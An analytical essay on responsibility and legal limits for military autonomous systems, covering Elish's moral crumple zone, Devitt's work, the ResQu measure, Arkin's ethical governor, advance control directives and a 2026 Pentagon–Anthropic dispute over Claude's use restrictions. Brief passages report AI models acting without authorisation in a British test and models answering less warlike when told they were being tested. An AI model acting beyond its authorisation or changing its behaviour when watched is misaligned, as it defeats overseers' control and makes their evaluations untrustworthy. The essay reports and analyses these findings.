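### Blame that lands on the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that someone will take the blame whether or not they deserve it. She calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that in an automated system the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. The aircraft had stalled so deeply that the stall warning fell silent. According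 to Crootof, it sounded again each time the pilot took the right steps, as if he were making a mistake.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) examines moral responsibility for civilian deaths involving hybrid human-machine systems. Armies often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost their judgement. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the army has put in a position where they cannot act well. She holds that people are morally responsible only if they are free to decide, understand the situation and are able to act. A hybrid system can remove all three conditions even when a person is recorded as having approved the action.

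She illustrates this with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The year before, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also made the safety system less sensitive because of its false alarms. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who was looking at her phone, faced criminal liability, but Uber did not. The driver was at fault, since she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. But psychologists have known since the 1940s that people's attention drifts when they monitor a machine, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert.

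Devitt's military example is the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The army punished members of the gunship crew and the ground team, as well as a general, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer. The penalties were light for 42 deaths, so the case supports Devitt's complaint that superiors don't give answers better than it supports the idea that operators take most of the blame. Operators do risk being scapegoated, but armies have more often blamed nobody. In the Patriot cases, the one officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand escaped discipline.

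Operators can also suffer even when no one officially blames them. Devitt describes "extreme moral witnesses", who watch a target closely enough to feel for him and then take part in killing him. This can cause moral injury, the lasting distress of violating one's conscience. She cites a 2019 US Air Force study in which about 6 per cent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and stresses that most do not. The opposite danger is that operators feel no responsibility, like the Israeli officer who said the machine made killing easier.

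Devitt suggests that software could keep operators morally engaged without injuring them by hiding or shortening disturbing footage, or by sharing it among a team. But an army might use such software to make killing comfortable, and the footage that distresses an operator may also show him that the target is a child. Her other proposals are safer. Researchers would ask operators when in a decision they felt free to disagree, able to act and responsible for the result, and armies would check new systems for psychological hazards as employers check machinery for physical ones. If officers never feel able to refuse a recommendation, the army can learn this from their reports before anyone dies.

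Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) add in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* that information flows both ways in a human-machine team, which makes it harder to tell who decided what. In one of their scenarios, a pilot attacks a convoy that sensor drones have classified as military, but the vehicles turn out to be carrying refugees. They argue that liability should depend on how the people and machines interacted, since having a human in the loop does not settle who is liable.

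### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much a person contributes to such a team's decisions. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the outcome, strike or no strike. The human share is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the recommendation is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

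share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

If the recommendation always settles the outcome, the share is 0. If it tells an observer nothing about the outcome, the share is 1.

Suppose the machine recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the person departs from its advice 1 per cent of the time, at random. Strikes still occur in half of cases, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 99 per cent chance that the person followed it and a 1 per cent chance that they did not:

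*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0664 + 0.0144 = 0.0808 bits

The human share is therefore about 8 per cent, even though every strike needs the person's approval. Douer and Meyer conclude that people often contribute little even when they have important functions, so policies that only require a human in the loop are misleading. The model could help a ministry compare two designs before buying either.

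The formula gives stranger results for other rates of departure:

| How often the person departs from the machine's advice, at random | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of cases | 8% |
| 10% of cases | 47% |
| 50% of cases | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

A person who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets the maximum score. A person who always does the opposite of what it recommends gets zero, because the recommendation predicts their decision perfectly. An officer who studies every file for an hour and agrees with the machine each time also gets zero. The score also depends on how common targets are. If the machine recommends a strike in only 1 per cent of cases, a person who departs from its advice at random 1 per cent of the time scores 58 per cent, because half of the strikes come from those departures.

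The model also assumes that conditions stay the same over time and that the person knows how good the machine is, and it leaves out time pressure. It gives an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine who caused a particular death. An older measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss, applies to single events. A person's score is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of other things that would have had to change before that person's choice decided the outcome. An officer who could have vetoed a strike alone scores 1. If a strike needed two approvals and three officers gave theirs, each scores 1/2. The officer with an 8 per cent share in the example above could have vetoed every strike, so by this measure he was fully responsible for each one.

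Neither number measures blame. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that a person who causes harm is criminally liable only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. An officer may have a low share because the army gave him 20 seconds per name, or because he had an hour and spent it on his phone. The formula gives both officers the same score, but only the second is clearly at fault. The machine is not morally responsible for the other 92 per cent either, since people chose its training data, set its threshold and decided how long the officer would have.

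## Building legal and moral limits into the system

Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have proposed limits that would apply before a weapon fires, whereas courts act after people have died. One approach would put legal rules into the weapon's software. Another would set conditions for the whole system of people and machines, and a third would have a commander sign written limits before each mission.

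### Arkin's ethical governor

Around 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, with US Army funding. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit it as the first program to reason explicitly about ethics. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it works in five steps:

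1. The sensors report what the target is and how certain they are. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not fire.
2. The program turns the sensor data and the mission map into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. A single match blocks the attack.
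4. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that destroys the target with the least other harm. If the harm is still too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the map listed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The program had not recognised the funeral itself, so the same rule would have protected soldiers firing mortars from between the graves but not mourners in an open field.

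In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. This was within its rules, which allowed limited civilian harm for a convoy of that importance. The designers had rated importance from 1 to 5 and set a permitted level of harm for each rating, up to "high" harm at 5. These settings were only illustrations. An army would need real ones, and the officer who rates a target 4 or 5 would then largely make the judgement about proportionality.

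The first step, classifying the situation, is a bigger problem because every later step depends on it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how to ensure that the robot does this correctly before it applies the rules. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Even with a perfect governor, the drone in section one that mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle might still have killed the farm workers.

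*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* compares the cemetery scenario with the American strike on the Kunduz hospital. Arkin's robot would normally carry the coordinates of hospitals and schools, and would not fire at anything marked with a red cross or red crescent. These safeguards work only if the sensors recognise the emblem and the coordinates are correct. The Pentagon's no-strike lists before Minab were out of date, and a governor that relied on them would have had the same outdated information.

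### Weapons that only refuse

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) makes a narrower proposal from Australia for "minimally-just" autonomy. The software would stop only attacks on protected symbols such as the Red Cross emblem, on protected sites, and on people signalling surrender. It would not weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Galliott argues that fear of speculative AI has kept armies from making their existing weapons more lawful.

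Such software could go into an ordinary guided missile. If the missile's camera detected a red cross on a roof in the last seconds of flight, the missile would steer into an empty field. The software can only cancel attacks and never selects a victim, so a government could adopt it without accepting autonomous weapons.

Software that cancels attacks on marked medical targets would still make mistakes. Suppose an army fires 1,000 missiles, ten of them at marked hospitals and ambulances. If the software recognises eight of the ten and wrongly cancels 1 per cent of the other 990 attacks, it prevents eight attacks on medical targets and wastes about ten missiles, which most armies ought to accept. But the enemy would have a reason to paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, which the law forbids. If this happened often, commanders would be tempted to switch the software off.

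The proposal also covers few of the people in danger, because most civilians and their homes carry no emblem. It would not have protected the families bombed in their houses in Gaza or the customers at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. A missile that recognised schools might not have hit the one in Minab, but a school is harder to recognise than a symbol designed to be seen from far away.

### Meaningful human control

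In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that cover people as well as software. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. Under the *tracing* condition, it must be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

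Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon. An autonomous weapon that attacks only submarines in an empty stretch of sea could meet both. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado arguably failed both, even though an operator approved the launch. The system did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly, and the crew had learned to trust classifications based on very broad criteria.

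It is less clear whose reasons should count. One Israeli officer said the objective of the bombing in Gaza was to destroy, and software that served this aim would have tracked its users' actual reasons well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, which excludes such a system. But someone must then decide which moral reasons apply before engineers can test whether a system tracks them.

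Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a group led from the US Army's research laboratory, find no agreed standard for "meaningful" human control. Some states and organisations want direct human oversight, while others accept control through programming. The researchers add that commanders have never had absolute control over soldiers and rely on routines to get close enough to it. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, which exposes misunderstandings before the mission starts. They then explain their detailed plans and the risks in a back briefing. A drone that only confirms it has received an order gives the commander much less information than these briefings do.

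In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO propose that people make every moral decision and machines only carry out those decisions. A guided torpedo meets this standard because its crew chose the ship. An uncrewed vessel told to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat probably does not. A mine set to explode at the sound of a certain type of ship falls in between, and the researchers concede that experts would have to judge such cases.

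Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off in timing. People who wait until the last moment to decide know more about the situation than those who decide early, but they have no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to correct them later, though jamming removes that ability.

### Signing limits in advance

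*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to keep commanders responsible when they cannot supervise a machine as it acts, for instance because it acts too fast to follow or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to speak for themselves. In an "advance control directive", a commander decides what a machine may do while it is out of contact and signs that decision. This would meet part of Sparrow's objection, since a person would have accepted responsibility before anyone died.

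Preparing the directive matters more than signing it. A team that includes lawyers, engineers and operators first runs the machine through simulated missions, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that the commander can follow each decision. The finished directive describes the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It also divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and specifies what the machine must record. Like a patient whose doctors withheld the facts, a commander who received only the favourable test results has not given informed consent.

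Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has worked badly. Care directives have helped some patients, but much evidence finds no link between them and the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not revise the agreement later. This consistency is also a weakness, because a drone cannot be relied on to detect when its orders no longer fit the situation, whereas a nurse can see that a directive written for terminal cancer was never meant to cover an allergic reaction to a bee sting.

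### A sample directive

A short directive for an armed drone on patrol might look like this:

| Clause | Limit |
|---|---|
| Area | Eight kilometres of road between two bridges and 200 metres on either side, but no attacks within 500 metres of the village clinic |
| Time | 02:00 to 04:00 on 14 May |
| Targets | Moving tanks and armoured personnel carriers that score at least 95 out of 100 for three seconds; no other vehicles, and nobody on foot |
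| Civilian limit | Zero: no attack if the cameras detect anyone outside a vehicle within 100 metres of the target |
| Abort conditions | Return to base if fog or smoke blocks the camera, if the drone is unsure of its position, after two attacks, or on command; if the link fails, continue until 04:00 |
| Signature | A major who has watched 200 simulated patrols |

On the night the major expects, a jammer cuts the link at 02:30. Ten minutes later two tanks drive onto the road with nobody near them, and the drone destroys the first. The second stops beside the clinic, so the drone does not attack it. At 03:15 fog comes in and the drone flies home. The major could not have intervened, but she had considered and authorised everything the drone did.

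On another night, the link fails at 02:30 and the river floods the village at 02:45. Rescuers borrow an old armoured personnel carrier to take families to higher ground. The major hears about it by radio at 02:50 but has no way to send the information to the drone. At 03:00 the drone finds an armoured carrier moving along the road, well away from the clinic, with nobody outside it. Every clause permits the attack, so the drone strikes the carrier and kills the families.

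The major had set the civilian limit at zero, but the drone could apply it only to people its cameras could detect. A pilot with live video might have noticed the carrier stopping at one house after another, or could have taken the major's call. The law requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The major knew this one was not, but she had no way to cancel the attack. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, investigators could trace the deaths to her, but the drone had stopped tracking her reasons. Arkin's governor would probably have allowed the attack too, because the sensors correctly identified an armoured carrier. A refusal-only weapon would have helped if the rescuers had painted a red cross on the roof.

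She could add a clause about carriers that stop at houses, but it wouldn't cover other situations she hasn't foreseen. Shorter missions would help more generally. If the flood comes at a random moment in a two-hour patrol, the drone follows outdated orders for an hour on average. Returning for fresh orders every 15 minutes would cut that average to seven and a half minutes, but the drone would spend much of the night flying back and forth. She could also order it to stop attacking when the link fails. That would have saved the families, but it would also let the enemy stop the drone's attacks with a jammer.

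### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out an Australian proposal for turning such limits into rules that a computer enforces. Its "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" is mainly for AI agents in business and government, but it includes a plan for armed forces.

Blycha and colleagues propose a register in which each military system has an entry tied to the defence organisation and a named officer. A planner would write an ordinary mission order and pair each paragraph with a rule in code. Before the system acted, a separate component would check the proposed act against those rules, then allow it, block it or refer it to an officer. If a drone lost its link, a dedicated chip on board would keep applying the rules. The drone would have authority to act only within the area, time and target types set by the commander.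 Some kinds of attack would need approval from both a commander and a legal officer. The worked example is an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and lethal autonomous weapons are left to a later paper.

Unlike a signed document, the chip could stop the drone's other software from exceeding the major's limits, and the records would show which version of her orders the drone carried. It would not have saved the families, because the directive it would have enforced allowed the attack. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a rule written in advance can omit something that turns out to matter, and they leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. A recall works only once it reaches the drone. If an attack needs live approval and the enemy is jamming the link, the commander has to give up the attack or approve it beforehand.

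The proposal also lacks evidence so far. Blycha and colleagues are running supercomputer simulations that compare the harm AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but have not reported results. They still have to specify how the system would withstand an enemy who forges its records or tampers with its orders.

### Reviewing a system that learns

The duty to review new weapons is hard to apply to software that changes after the lawyers have approved it. Blycha and colleagues argue that an update, retraining or learning in the field should trigger a fresh review, since the army is no longer using the system the lawyers reviewed. They propose a register that would record the exact state of the reviewed software. Later checks would detect any change, and an unauthorised change could end the system's authority to act.

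The simplest policy is to freeze the software before the review and let it learn only at base, with new tests before the next version flies. But an enemy who finds a decoy that works can then keep using it until the army approves an update. Blycha and colleagues suggest a compromise for a component that learns from officers' past decisions. The component may narrow what the system is allowed to do, but only people may widen it. If it learns the wrong lesson, the system will probably pass up a target.

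Testing software against a low error limit takes thousands of trials. In the Ukrainian example above, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 non-military objects. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is that low, testers need about 6,000 non-military objects in a row without an error, because (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.05. If the software makes one mistake, they need about 9,500 objects in total. An army that retrains the software every month would need to repeat the test each time.

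The test objects must also resemble those where the weapon will be used. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that a weapon's reliability depends as much on where soldiers use it as on what it is. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a desert. Similarly, 6,000 correct answers in a forest are weak evidence of how a system will perform on farmland. Pictures of the same simulated village are also not independent tests, even if there are 6,000 of them.

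A high score from the software is not enough because, as Devitt points out, it shows only that an object fits the software's model. Reviewers should therefore have people try to deceive the system, and pass on the results. In Australia's official account of its controls, which Devitt summarises, identifying the system's limits through testing is one stage in a sequence that continues through the decisions to deploy and use the weapon. If testers find that the software fails in fog, the commander can add fog to the abort conditions, as the major did.

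### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Arkin thinks robots could eventually behave more ethically in war than human soldiers, though not perfectly. His best argument is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may have three seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, while a robot can wait and see. Robots also lack anger and fear, may have better sensors, and can combine information faster. If they worked alongside soldiers, they could report crimes that the soldiers' comrades would not.

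He supports this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property unnecessarily or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

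These figures matter to anyone who compares machines with the soldiers described in the manuals, but they cover only human soldiers, and nobody has equivalent figures for robots in the same streets. Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians, including revenge, the wish to punish a population and military usefulness, and calls such thinking alien to AI. But a commander who thinks this way could order a robot to kill civilians. Robots might prevent crimes that soldiers commit against orders, but they would carry out criminal orders unless something like the governor stopped them, and the governor's design lets operators override its rules.

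*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an October essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues for keeping people in charge. Ramos begins with his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

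Ramos nevertheless thinks letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat would be a mistake. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent from context, while software only compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data will not change this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He also says that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day.

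His story supports Arkin's view at least as well as his own. Exhausted people under fire agreed with one another and were wrong. Software that knew where every Ranger was might have flagged the error, though with only the same reports it might also have fired. His claim that software can never judge is a prediction, and many predictions of that kind about AI have proved wrong. Even if he is right, software that only calculates probabilities could hit fewer bystanders than a tired platoon. He is also too optimistic about airspace, where the Patriot batteries made their mistakes. His conduct after the incident supports his view better. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own, and a more accurate machine would not replace that acceptance of responsibility.

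Armies could test the disagreement by giving software the view through soldiers' sights, but no control of a weapon, and recording when it would have fired. Investigators would compare the software's choices and the soldiers' with what was really there, including in cases where the soldiers held their fire. The test would require thousands of encounters and honest investigators, whom armies have often lacked.

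They need not wait for the result before adopting the kind of software Ramos says might have helped him. This software can warn against an attack but cannot order one. It resembles Galliott and Scholz's proposal, except that the person can overrule it. The main risk is again automation bias, since a platoon leader twenty hours into a firefight may assume that shooting is permitted because the software has given no warning.

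## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

The limits described in the previous section would mostly come from the armed forces that use the weapons. In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, insisted on two of its own, refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and two federal courts then reached opposite results under two different laws. The underlying question is who, in a democracy, decides what military machines may do.

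### What American policy allows

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation. Human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks along a road for two hours could therefore comply even if nobody approves the attack on each tank.

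The testing rules are stricter. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop the attack or ask an operator for input. Any change in how the weapon operates, including one caused by machine learning, requires new tests.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for "urgent military need".

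The directive exempts cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The last exemption appears to cover decision-support software such as Maven.

Everyone in this process answers to the secretary of defence, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Since 2023, Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, disclose any waiver, and report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These provisions do not give Congress the power to approve or reject a weapon.

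The 2023 version was still in force in spring 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the 2023 definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### From a contract to a blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the two uses now in dispute. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth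 up to $200 million.

That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 pm on 27 February to accept it. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

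Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on civilian work. Claude was still part of Maven when the war against Iran began the following morning.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei and now called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

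### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, which Congress assigned to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand:

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
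| Court | Federal district court in California (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First order | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in place |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

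Lin's March order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In August she found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The government had dropped its claim that the company had a backdoor. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael insisted, despite a ruling by Lin, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He had a legal basis for this, because her rulings did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

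The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that in April the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing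 En Banc*, also thinks Congress had different threats in mind.

The courts also disagreed about motive. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks broke down. This explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but less well why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties with the company, including on work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic could have secretly altered Claude whatever the contract permitted. If the Pentagon feared this, a signed contract would not have removed the fear.

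On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin's ruling against the wider ban was still in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

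### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. Civilian control requires officers to carry out lawful decisions they think are wrong, and it would be odd if a software company could block a decision that a general could not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of software that military operations depend on.

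The government also had practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. That would work poorly in battle, much like the rule after 2003 that Patriot crews had to ask the Air Force before each launch. Michael was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, because he feared the company might disable its software. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

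A supplier can also change its terms later. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An army that has built its planning around one company's model would find it hard to switch during a war. This is a good reason to avoid depending on any single supplier, even one that has accepted every term.

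The argument is strongest when a company tries to approve particular operations, and weaker when it only states in advance what it will not sell, because the Pentagon can then buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin accepted that it was free to choose one. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that the government had real worries about Claude's reliability as a product, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law authorised.

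The principle that the law should set the limits also depends on the law containing them. The law of war binds the Pentagon whatever its contracts permit. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the question of how much a machine may decide largely to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can waive. Elected legislators have not voted on whether a language model may select people to kill.

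### Anthropic's case

Amodei objected to using Claude for autonomous killing because he thought it was not reliable enough, given how serious a mistake would be. He told Michael in January that Anthropic knew its models' "edge cases, and failure modes" and was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in war. He also wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

He objected to mass surveillance for a different reason. Software can combine scattered records on millions of people in ways that lawmakers did not expect when they wrote existing law, so a use might be lawful even though voters in a democracy would reject it.

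Drinkall's simulated air wars and the British test of July 2026, both described above, support the claim about reliability. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of the models that acted without authorisation in the British test. That is awkward for the company, but it is also the kind of failure Amodei had warned about.

The government's lawyers came close to agreeing with him when they argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon cannot tell whether a supplier has tampered with a model, it will also struggle to show that the model works as expected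 in combat, which Directive 3000.09 requires. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, since the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque model.

The Pentagon could reply that it tests each new version of Claude itself, and that its own engineers should decide whether a weapon is ready. That is a fair argument about who has authority, but it is less reassuring about safety, because models in Chupilkin's experiment gave far less warlike answers when told they were being tested.

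The two limits would also prevent less than the publicity suggests. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models, so its "veto" does little to threaten the Pentagon or protect civilians. The limits do not cover decision support, so Claude could help rank targets in Iran without breaching either one, and they would not have saved the school in Minab.

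Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. It told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post. Three days earlier, Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI's agreement presumably contains it in some form. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he may have been biased because OpenAI is a competitor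 and Anthropic had lost the Pentagon as a customer that day.

Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

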